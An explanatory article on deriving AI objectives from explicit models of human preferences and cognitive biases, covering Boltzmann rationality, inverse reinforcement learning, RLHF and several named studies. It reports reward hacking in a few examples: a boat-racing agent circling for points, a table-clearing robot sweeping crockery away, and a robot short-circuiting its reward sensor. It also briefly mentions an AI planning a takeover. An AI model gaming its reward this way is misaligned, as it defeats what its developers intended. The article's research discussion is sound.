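# Specifying AI objectives through explicit models of human preferences and biases

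## Preferences, biases and AI objectives: the basic ideas

Many AI systems pursue an objective, which is a formal statement of what counts as doing well, and try to satisfy it as fully as they can. AI alignment is the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and one of its central questions is where the objective should come from. In one approach, developers give the system an explicit mathematical model of what people prefer and of the biases that make their choices depart from those preferences, and the system derives its objective from the model. The approach takes its account of preference from economics and its list of biases from psychology.

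### Why developers infer objectives

Developers can write an objective by hand when success is easy to state. For example, they can reward a language model whenever its answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. Even then, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that somebody has to decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

Most of what people want from machines is hard to put into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The robot's objective has to be a function of its sensor readings, and nobody has a ready formula for calculating how clean a table is from camera pixels. A developer can write down something close, such as the number of objects left on the table, but a robot could then get a perfect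 score by sweeping the crockery onto the floor. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) recounts an early real case, in which an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles, and never finished the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, illustrates it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result.

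Careful designers run into the problem too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, observed that designers check a reward against the training situations they have in mind, but the agent later encounters situations they did not anticipate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) attributes part of the problem to users who understand their own task only implicitly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still lists redundant terms, reward hacking and a mismatch with human preferences as recurring failures.

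People can, however, often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify, which is the main argument for inferring objectives from what people do and say. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human judgements on short video clips, though they saw no clear way to write a reward for a backflip by hand. But a system that starts from nothing may need a great many judgements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore combines a rough reward function written by a person with human comparisons that the system uses to correct it.

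### Rewards, policies, preferences and planners

A person who decides at each break in the working day whether to smoke can illustrate the basic terms. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number, and an agent tries to make the total large. A *utility function* does the same for whole outcomes, such as a year without cigarettes. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each situation, for instance "smokes at nine breaks in ten, never at home". A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. It is distinct from the person's choices, since someone can rank a life without cigarettes above the present one and still smoke.

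Economists have often set that distinction aside. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that in standard rational choice theory, preferences are inferred directly from choices and called "revealed preferences". That is safe only if people reliably choose what they prefer, and they do not. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic way in which people's choices or judgements depart from what would serve their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention loss aversion and inconsistency over time, along with mental limits such as forgetting and planning only a few steps ahead.

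They use *planner* to mean whatever connects a person's reward function to the person's behaviour. If R is the reward function, π the policy and p the planner, then p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. An overconfident person and a cautious one may want exactly the same things, and so have the same R, but still behave differently because the overconfident person's planner leads to schemes that seldom work. A *bias model* explicitly describes both R and p, and so how this person's preferences and biases jointly produce the choices that an observer sees.

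### Interpreting people, and directing the system

If developers have a model of the smoker's biases, they can use it to interpret behaviour. When the system sees the person buy cigarettes, it uses the model to work out how much the purchase counts as evidence of what the person wants, and later evidence can change the objective. Alternatively, developers can fix the preferences in the model as the system's objective, or as a limit on what the system may do. The difference matters most when the model is wrong, because a system that is still interpreting behaviour may correct itself when the next observation doesn't fit, while one with a fixed objective keeps pursuing the wrong goal.

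Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip paper, discussed in a separate essay a plan that needs both. The system would observe the user, infer the user's preferences, then try to make the world better by those preferences. He argued that the whole plan depends on the model of human error. A perfectly accurate predictor of human behaviour only lets a system imitate people. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard, and only the error model provides that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took interpretation further than most by treating even a designer's fully written-out reward function as an observation about what the designer wants. They had the agent plan cautiously in situations unlike those in its training.

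Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, instead proposed limiting an AI by giving the AI itself human-like biases, such as the planning fallacy, so that it would fail at planning a takeover. They warned that some of these biases can lead to irrational behaviour, and that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from the design.

### Boltzmann rationality

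The most common model of human choice in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random errors. For a choice between two options the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

where P is the probability that the person picks the better option, d is the difference in reward between the two, and β is a number that sets the size of the errors. Take a difference of 1. At β = 0 the person picks the better option half the time, which is a coin toss. At β = 1 the figure is 73%, at β = 3 it is 95%, and as β grows without limit the errors vanish. A larger d works in the same direction as a larger β, so people on this model blunder often over trifles and seldom when much is at stake. With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(β × its expected reward).

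Jeon, Milli and Dragan give a respectable argument for the Boltzmann formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). They imagine a person who settles for "good enough" and so falls short of the best available reward by some average amount. Many patterns of choice have that same shortfall. If a modeller picks the one that assumes least else about the person (the one with maximum entropy), the result is the Boltzmann formula, with a lower β for a bigger shortfall. The formula is also convenient because it covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and even presses of a stop button. Researchers still use it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, uses it to describe a person's inability to optimise the true reward.

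Only the product of β and d enters the formula, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can make the same choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can estimate β without a known reward to calibrate against, and that researchers usually, in effect, set it to 1. Under the formula, errors also vanish when the gap between options is very large, but real raters still make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however large the gap.

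### What random error cannot represent

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose such a person smokes on nine occasions in ten, and let d now stand for the reward of smoking minus the reward of abstaining. With P = 0.9 and β = 1, the formula gives exp(d) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so d is ln 9, or about 2.2. A system that relies on the formula therefore concludes that smoking is worth about 2.2 units more to this person than abstaining, when the person would actually prefer to abstain.

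The model estimates that the person prefers smoking at every positive β, although the estimated gap shrinks to 0.73 units at β = 3 and grows to 22 at β = 0.1. When β is positive, the formula never gives the worse option a probability above one half. At β = 0, both options always have a probability of one half, so choices carry no information about preferences. Random error therefore cannot explain someone who takes the worse option nine times in ten. A negative β would fit the smoking, but it describes a person who aims at the worse outcome in everything, not somebody who wants to quit and otherwise manages life sensibly.

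More data does not help either, because each additional cigarette makes the system more certain of the wrong answer. If the person prefers abstaining, the formula allows at most an even chance of smoking on each occasion. Ten occasions with nine cigarettes therefore favour "smoking is worth 2.2 units more" over "abstaining is better" by about 40 to 1. A hundred occasions in the same proportion favour it by roughly 10,000 trillion to 1. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that to get such a case right, the model would have to treat the person's decision as a coin that happens to come up tails each time. Under the model, it is far more likely that the person wanted the result.

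A bias model explains the smoker's behaviour by adding a term for the bias. Suppose the person prefers abstaining by 1 unit, but the nearness of the next cigarette adds a pull of 3.2 units at the moment of choice. The sum is again 2.2 in favour of smoking, and the model again predicts smoking on nine occasions in ten, but now the system infers that the person wants to quit. (Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, an excessive weight on immediate rewards, as the bias term.) However, a pull of 1.2 and a genuine liking for smoking worth 1 unit also add up to 2.2, so the record of smoking alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Evans gave Davey (2018) a more everyday example in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, in which a person who promised to clean the house gets a last-minute invitation to a party and cannot resist. That could be a bias, or it could reflect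 how much the person values living for the moment.

Besides giving in to temptation, people err systematically by repeating earlier choices, out of habit or because they never reconsidered them. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who walks to work by route A four days running although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality treats each day's error as independent, so even a system that knows the person's goal predicts route B on the fifth day.

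β is still worth estimating. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with built-in biases whose behaviour no positive β describes exactly. When they fitted β to calibration data and then inferred rewards from demonstrations, the results beat the default of 1 for short-sighted people and for people who attend only to the most intense moments of an experience. For over-optimistic people the fitting made no difference, and a system with the true bias model often did much better than either. This is about what one would expect. A lower β makes a system less confident in poor evidence, which limits the damage, but it cannot make the smoker's cigarettes count as anything other than evidence for smoking.

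### Learning from behaviour and learning from verdicts

The smoker calculation is a very small case of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches, by trial and error, for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the method's pitfalls, give the example of an expert driver. The states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and a model of the car's dynamics connects them. The system starts with a range of candidate reward functions, computes how probable each would make the driver's actual steering and braking, and gives more weight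 to the candidates that make them more probable. Many candidates will fit, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all driving equally good. Ng and Russell therefore favoured reward functions under which the observed policy scores as far above its alternatives as possible. The data don't include the driver's values, so the answer also depends on how the developer assumes values and actions are linked. The first studies assumed optimal behaviour, and the field soon moved to the Boltzmann formula.

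Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead. In Christiano and colleagues' version, people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to score behaviour so that the Boltzmann formula, applied to the scores, predicted people's choices. The agent was trained to raise its score. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. With language models, raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that a fixed β treats raters' errors as uniform noise, so the reward model learns a bias that many raters share as though it were a preference. RLHF is still widely used, now alongside automatic checks for mathematics and code and rubrics that another model uses to mark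 answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between learned reward models, which apply almost anywhere but need human comparisons and can be opaque, and automatic checks, which are reliable but need outcomes that a program can verify.

Researchers take four approaches to the smoker's problem. Evans and colleagues build known biases into a model of human behaviour and use it to infer preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes, so developers must add assumptions about human values. A third group would specify less in advance and have the system either learn the biases from data, as Shah and his co-authors tried, or stay uncertain about what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have a complete set of preferences to model, and would hold an AI system to standards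 that suit its social role. These researchers disagree about how accurate a bias model must be, whether it works in language-model training, what to do when preferences change, and whether a capable system would keep the model its developers gave it.

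## The case for modelling human biases explicitly

Evans and colleagues would deal with the smoker's problem by writing a program that models how a biased person plans. The program turns preferences, beliefs and biases into behaviour, and an AI system runs it in reverse to infer all three from what somebody does. The approach assumes that many mistakes have causes a modeller can describe. Evans and colleagues modelled mistakes that come from false beliefs, such as walking to a closed restaurant because you think it is open, and from inconsistency over time, such as giving in to a temptation you had planned to resist.

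### Hyperbolic discounting

People usually give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a higher k means a more impatient person. With d in days, k = 1 is extreme, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. In that case, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both offers are 30 days further away, the $100 counts as 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 counts as 110/32 = 3.44, so the person would rather wait for the larger sum. But on day 30 the $100 is available immediately, and the person takes it.

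The preference reverses because an extra day's wait reduces a reward's value by a smaller proportion when the wait is far off. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with general discounting, describes this with the ratio between the weights on two dates, which depends on when the person evaluates it. At k = 1, a one-day wait that starts now leaves 1/2 of the value, while one that starts in nine days leaves 10/11. Waiting for $110 instead of taking $100 is worthwhile only if the extra day leaves at least 100/110 of the value, which is also 10/11. This person is therefore indifferent when the $100 is exactly nine days away, prefers the $110 when it is further off, and prefers the $100 when it is sooner.

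Exponential discounting multiplies an offer's value by the same factor γ for each day of delay, so the offer a person prefers a month ahead is still the one they prefer on the day. It is the only form of discounting that never produces such reversals, a result that *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits to work going back to 1955. Most inverse reinforcement learning nevertheless assumes exponential discounting.

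### Naive and sophisticated planners

People with the same discounting formula can plan differently, depending on whether they predict their own change of mind. A *naive* planner assumes their future self will weigh the options as they do now, while a *sophisticated* planner correctly predicts the reversal and plans around it.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits a step after that give 30. At k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is more than the 0 from going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The naive planner therefore buys the membership and never uses it, while the sophisticated planner predicts this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate also define a *resolute* planner,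 who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

In Evans and colleagues' program, the value of an action is its immediate utility, multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), plus the expected value of whatever the person does next. The naive and sophisticated planners differ only in the delay, d, they use to simulate that next choice. The naive planner makes the delay one step longer, as seen from today. The sophisticated planner resets it to zero, because the reward will be close by then. Both planners choose by the Boltzmann formula, so the model allows for random error as well as bias.

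### Two walks to a restaurant

Evans and colleagues tried the method on a small grid map with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the cafe, but it takes her past the second donut branch, where she stops to eat. Her route makes little sense for an unbiased person, who would have gone to the first branch, which was closer, if they preferred donuts, or continued to the cafe if they preferred that. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the second donut branch.

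Some invented numbers show how the same tastes can produce both walks. Suppose that with no delay a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the cafe 25, that k = 1, and that delays are counted in steps. The donut stores are 3 and 4 steps from the start, and the cafe is 6 steps away by the short route and 8 by the long one. At the start, the cafe is worth 25/7 ≈ 3.6 to Alice and the nearer donut store 10/4 = 2.5, so she heads for the cafe by the short route. At the door of the second donut store, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth 25/3 ≈ 8.3, so she goes in. Beth knows that she would do the same if she took the short route. From the start, that donut is worth 10/5 = 2 to her and the cafe by the long route is worth 25/9 ≈ 2.8, so she takes the long route.

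Alice's walk therefore says quite a lot about how much she likes the cafe. With these distances it fits a naive planner only if the meal is worth between 17.5 and 30. Below 17.5 she would have gone to the nearer donut store, and above 30 she would have walked past the second one. Evans and colleagues' model reached the same kind of conclusion: if Alice is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donuts, but not too much more. (Their version also splits each meal into an immediate and a delayed utility, which allows some food to be especially tempting.)

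The system in their study jointly inferred five unknowns: what each restaurant is worth to the person, what the person believes about which ones are open, the discount parameter k, the amount of random error, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. It started with every value equally likely within fixed limits, then reweighted combinations of values as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If Alice knows the map, the two remaining explanations were that she is naive or that her choices are very noisy.

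If the Noodle Shop is closed and Beth may not know it, she could have set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. The system kept this explanation alongside the possibilities that she was avoiding temptation or had made a random error. It also worked out how the unknowns depend on each other. For example, a strong belief that the shop was open explains her walk only if she likes noodles.

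In the most striking case, the same person eats at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to reach the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe, because temptation can explain the donuts, while a long walk around a donut store is hard to explain if the person prefers donuts. A model without time inconsistency infers the opposite preference and has to treat the detour as noise, which also makes its predictions of later choices vague. However, 0.59 is close to even, and the figure rises if the modeller assumes at the outset that very noisy behaviour is unlikely, so the result depends partly on that assumption.

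### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Nobody can look up Alice's true preferences, so Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgement. In their first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and had already seen two earlier episodes suggesting that the walker liked the cafe. They rated four explanations for plausibility on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. The alternatives included wanting variety, liking a long walk and preferring donuts. This is some evidence that people find explanations based on temptation natural, although the earlier episodes had steered them away from the simplest alternative, a preference for donuts.

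The second experiment included no earlier episodes to go on, and the walker might be mistaken about which restaurants were open. Participants wrote explanations in their own words, 31 people for Alice and 40 for Beth, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched parts of the model. The model's three most plausible explanations for each walk were the same as the participants'. In both cases, false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above time inconsistency. For example, Alice might not have known about the nearer donut store, or might have liked the second one better. One reason temptation ranks lower in the model is that it fits only a narrow range of utilities, as in the 17.5 to 30 example.

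In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut visits and one cafe visit, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%. They give a margin of 7 points either way, which allows for an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people see a preference for the cafe. It is better evidence that people don't simply assume a person values most whatever they choose most often. If they did, nearly all of them would have said donuts.

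These experiments measure agreement with human judges, who could be wrong about Alice too. In *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project page for the Future of Life Institute, which recommended the project for a grant, Kumar (2016) explains that the researchers treated human judgement as a gold standard only for simple, everyday situations, because the algorithms were still so primitive. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) supports part of that choice. People in the study predicted how others would divide money, and a model that updates a probability distribution over the other person's utility function fitted their predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives. People therefore seem to infer utilities in roughly the way the algorithm does, though they could make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues listed replacing human judges and using more realistic settings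 as priorities.

Their framework extends to other biases. Kumar describes a companion paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, which added procrastination, greedy or short-sighted planning, and planning by rough simulation, and covered them all in one short model. The paper also showed that an algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour can make arbitrarily bad mistakes about people with these biases.

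### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

The restaurant study left open how much a bias model gains over the usual assumption of random error, and whether biased people are simply harder to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested both across eight kinds of departure from rational choice. They built each one by changing a part of the Bellman equation, which describes the best possible behaviour in a sequence of decisions:

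V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) ]

V(s) is the total reward a person can expect from state s onwards by acting as well as possible. For each action a, the sum takes every state s′ that might come next and multiplies its probability by the reward r for getting there plus the value of being there discounted by γ. The "max" then selects the action with the highest sum. Because V appears on both sides, a computer starts with a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that there is exactly one solution when γ is below 1, and that economists and machine-learning researchers have both used this equation as the basis for methods of inferring preferences.

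A perfectly rational person in these simulations follows the equation as it stands. The biased ones follow an altered version.

| Departure from rationality | Change to the equation | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Random error (Boltzmann) | A softened maximum, governed by β, replaces "max" | Usually takes the best action, sometimes a worse one |
| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n, then rescales | For n above 1, treats likely outcomes as nearly certain |
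| Optimism or pessimism | Shifts probability towards good or bad outcomes | Over- or underestimates the chance of success |
| Prospect bias | Passes rewards through a curve that flattens large ones and can magnify losses | Shows loss aversion, and reacts too little to size |
| Extremal | Partly replaces the sum of rewards with the largest single reward | Seeks the most intense moment |
| Short-sighted discounting | Lowers γ | Gives little weight to later rewards |
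| Short horizon | Applies the update only h times | Ignores everything more than h steps away |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divides reward plus future value by a term that grows with k | Overweights immediate rewards |

For instance, if a move has a 0.8 chance of succeeding, a person with an illusion of control at n = 2 acts as though the chance were 0.94.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers can't assign a real person a bias and have no independent record of what that person wants. Participants could report their preferences, but the reports may be biased too. With simulated people the true reward function is known, so the researchers could measure how much probability the system ended up giving it. They scored the system by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The log loss is 0 when the probability is 100%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and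 1.39 when it is 25%.

### Why mistakes can be informative

Chan and colleagues found that a system can learn more about a person's reward function from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour, if it models the bias correctly. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. They generated 20 small random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions, and let the system watch for 3, 15 or 30 steps. In this part of the study, the system knew which bias the person had and how strong it was. With enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the system learned more about the reward than it could from a rational person. Optimism helped most. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The pattern held in a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice, where a wrong move could drop the person into a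 hole.

The researchers' driving simulation shows how short-sighted planning can reveal a person's preferences. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, while keeping up speed. The researchers gave the driver one of four reward functions, which differed only in how much speed matters. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four, so an observer who sees the merge learns almost nothing about how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead merges only when speed matters less. When it matters enough, the short-sighted driver leaves the road to get past the front car. Although this is terrible driving, an observer can infer from it that the driver cares a lot about speed.

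The log losses were 0.690 at a horizon of three steps, 0.824 at five and 1.383 at seven. This means the system typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%, 44% and 25% respectively, and 25% is no better than guessing among the four candidates. A second inference method, which returns a single best estimate, also did worst with the most far-sighted driver, even though the researchers started its search at the true answer.

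An observer can learn about a person's reward from their behaviour only if the behaviour changes when the reward does. Chan and colleagues measure this by mutual information, which is how much knowing a person's policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. They prove that it can be zero when the person is rational. Suppose a person chooses between an option worth θ, where θ is 1, 2 or 3, and an option worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, whatever θ is. A person who follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time when θ is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. After enough choices, an observer who knows β can work out θ.

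Alice's lunch is another example. If an unbiased person walks to the cafe, an observer can infer only that the cafe is worth more to them than a donut, or more than 10 in the invented numbers. When Alice fails to get there, an observer who knows that she is naive and that k = 1 can infer that its value to her is between 17.5 and 30.

That condition matters because an observer who doesn't know β can't tell θ = 2 at β = 1 from θ = 1 at β = 2. Without the bias model, most of the extra information is lost. Chan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational. They even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would suit a robot that infers the reward function for use elsewhere, but a robot that copied the demonstration would drive off the road.

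### Worse than no inference

In the other half of the study, the system wrongly assumed that each biased person made only random errors, with β = 10. Its inferences were so poor that it could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its starting probabilities. The loss from using the wrong model was also much larger than the differences between biases.

The smoker who would rather abstain shows how evidence can make a system's estimate worse. If the system starts with even odds on the two possible preferences, its log loss is 0.69. After it sees the person smoke on nine of ten occasions, it gives the true preference a probability of only about 2%, and its log loss rises to 3.7. A hundred occasions at the same rate would raise it to about 37. The same problem arises in the ice world, where a person who can plan only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because they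 can't see the large one further off. A system that assumes the person's mistakes are random concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one.

Approximate bias models recovered much of the loss. In many cases the system did far better than under the random-error assumption when it had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, a low γ for a short horizon or the reverse. This is probably the most useful result in the study for anyone who wants to build such a system, since nobody will ever measure a person's k exactly. But the two findings need different levels of accuracy. A rough model can beat the assumption of random error, while learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still takes a precise model. (Later theoretical work puts formal bounds on what a wrong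 model costs.)

The system also had to be given the kind of bias, or something close to it, in advance, and each simulated person had only one. Real people have several at once, including some that psychologists have not yet described. The worlds were tiny, except in the driving task, which had one scenario and four possible rewards. Chan and colleagues present the study as an analysis of what is possible, not as a practical algorithm. An earlier attempt to learn the planner from data had brought only limited benefits.

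### What a correct bias model leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that even if a system has the right discounting model and unlimited observations of a person's behaviour in one environment, the reward function can still be too ambiguous to determine what the person should do under a different form of discounting. This matters because a system meant to help someone overcome impatience has to plan less impatiently than they do.

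In the original gym example, the person loses 1 unit of utility by joining and 16 by exercising, then gains 30 in benefits. Suppose a second person gains 1 from joining, loses only 1.5 by exercising and then gains 1 in benefits. If both are naive with k = 1, joining is worth 1 to each of them at the start, and exercising is worth −1 to each once they have joined. They therefore behave identically, including in their random errors. Without discounting, however, exercise is worth 14 to the first person and −0.5 to the second. A helpful system should push the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it can't tell them apart from these choices, however many it observes.

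This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues, because their system chose from a short list of reward functions, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including odd ones that move value from being fit to owning a membership card. Observing people in other situations would also help. If each person could sign a binding commitment today to exercise tomorrow, the plan would be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the first and about −0.4 to the second, so only the first would sign. A bias model is useful here because it shows which situations would separate the two explanations. Even so, a developer who relies on ordinary behaviour in a single setting must also assume something about which rewards are plausible.

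### Later work, and data from real people

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning uses no list of biases. Rawat and Rust describe how a Google Maps team inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the overall quality of its route recommendations by 16 to 24%. Drivers choosing a route probably don't face much temptation, and the case for bias models is much stronger for smoking or unused gym memberships. Still, the Google Maps result shows that the usual assumptions can be good enough for a valuable product.

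Research since 2025 has moved towards realistic settings, although it often still uses simulated people. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) modelled drivers who overlook things, such as a Californian who pays no attention to ice. In a simple simulated world, standard inverse reinforcement learning couldn't reproduce this behaviour, even when it could adjust the driver's randomness, discounting and liking for ice. They also recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes taken from real recordings, using about 12 minutes of driving for each driver. The method was given the drivers' reward function, so the study addressed only half of the problem, inferring biases when preferences are known. Banerjee and colleagues name validation on human behaviour as an important next step.

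In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught an artificial learner in person. The learner used a model of two biases or shortcuts in human reasoning to detect when its teacher had probably misjudged what it understood, and adjusted its feedback accordingly. People taught it more informatively than they taught learners without such a model, and found its feedback more helpful. The task was a simple proof of concept, but the study suggests that a system can use a bias model to get better evidence from people, as well as to interpret the evidence it already has.

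The most direct test on human behaviour comes from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes no limit on how far ahead people plan. Their model assumes limited foresight that varies with the situation. On episodes the system hadn't seen, the share of actions it predicted correctly rose from 54.9% to 64.7% for pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for drivers. A version that kept a person's mix of planning depths fixed throughout each episode reached 61.7% and 67.5%, so letting foresight change from moment to moment accounts for part of the gain.

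Plain imitation, which copies actions without inferring preferences, still predicted better, at 68.9% and 79.4%. This is a limited objection, because the purpose of the bias model is to find out what a person wants, which imitation can't do. But the study offers little evidence on how well the bias model does this. The reward functions inferred with and without limited foresight were similar, with correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, compared with about 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88 between repeated runs of the same method. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better account of how people plan, and what they seemed to want changed only modestly. Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, so the study can't show which of the two inferred versions is closer to them.

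## The case that assumptions about human values must be written in

If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, more observation alone could not have settled which of Kim and colleagues' two reward functions was closer to the truth. They imagine a system that knows what a person would do in every situation, and prove that it still can't work out what the person wants without a *normative assumption*. This is an assumption about what counts as a preference or as a mistake, and it can't be learned by observing behaviour.

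### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the person's policy π picks one action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The system has complete information about the policy and about how the environment responds to each action, so observing the person further would add nothing. Its only task is to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R that are "compatible", meaning that p(R) = π.

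Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. A planner that ignores its input and always outputs the policy π will turn any reward function R into π. The theorem also shows that if a planner can produce a policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it follows that behaviour constrains only the combination of planner and reward.

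Some of the familiar ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision, and watching a rational person in enough different environments can resolve the rest. An unknown planner creates a more serious ambiguity. New environments don't necessarily reduce it, because the system can split the person's behaviour there into a planner and a reward in just as many ways.

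### One donut, three explanations

Suppose a person walks past a plate with one donut on it and eats the donut. The person could either eat it or leave it, and at least three explanations fit the choice perfectly.

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for leaving | Planner | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational donut lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Offer more donuts |
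| Anti-rational donut hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Remove the plate |
| Person who acts regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Always eats | Nothing, since no outcome is better than another |

Armstrong and Mindermann build the same trio for a person's whole life. The first reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The second is its negative, paired with a planner that minimizes reward. The third is zero everywhere, paired with a planner that contains the person's policy.

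Even if the person later crosses town for a donut, pays double for it and tells everyone how much they love donuts, that doesn't settle what they want. These are actions too, and someone who aims at the worst outcome in everything would do all of them. The sensible explanation might be that this person likes donuts, is on a diet and gave in. That also fits the record, but the record gives no reason to prefer it to the other three explanations.

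Nobody would seriously conclude that a person who eats donuts hates them, but the behaviour alone gives no reason to reject that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. They also note that to calculate how well a reward function explains some behaviour, a system has to sum over all the possible planners, so it needs a starting probability for each one. Suppose it gives the rational planner 0.9 and the anti-rational planner 0.1, and treats loving and hating donuts as equally likely. After the person eats a donut, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the person loving donuts. That probability is still 0.9 after ten thousand donuts, because it comes entirely from the assumption about planners.

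### What the ambiguity can cost

A system's *regret* is how much less reward it gets than a system that knew the true reward function from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann take their regret bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies an agent whose observed reward may differ from the true reward. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum score. If the error can take any form, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible for any policy.

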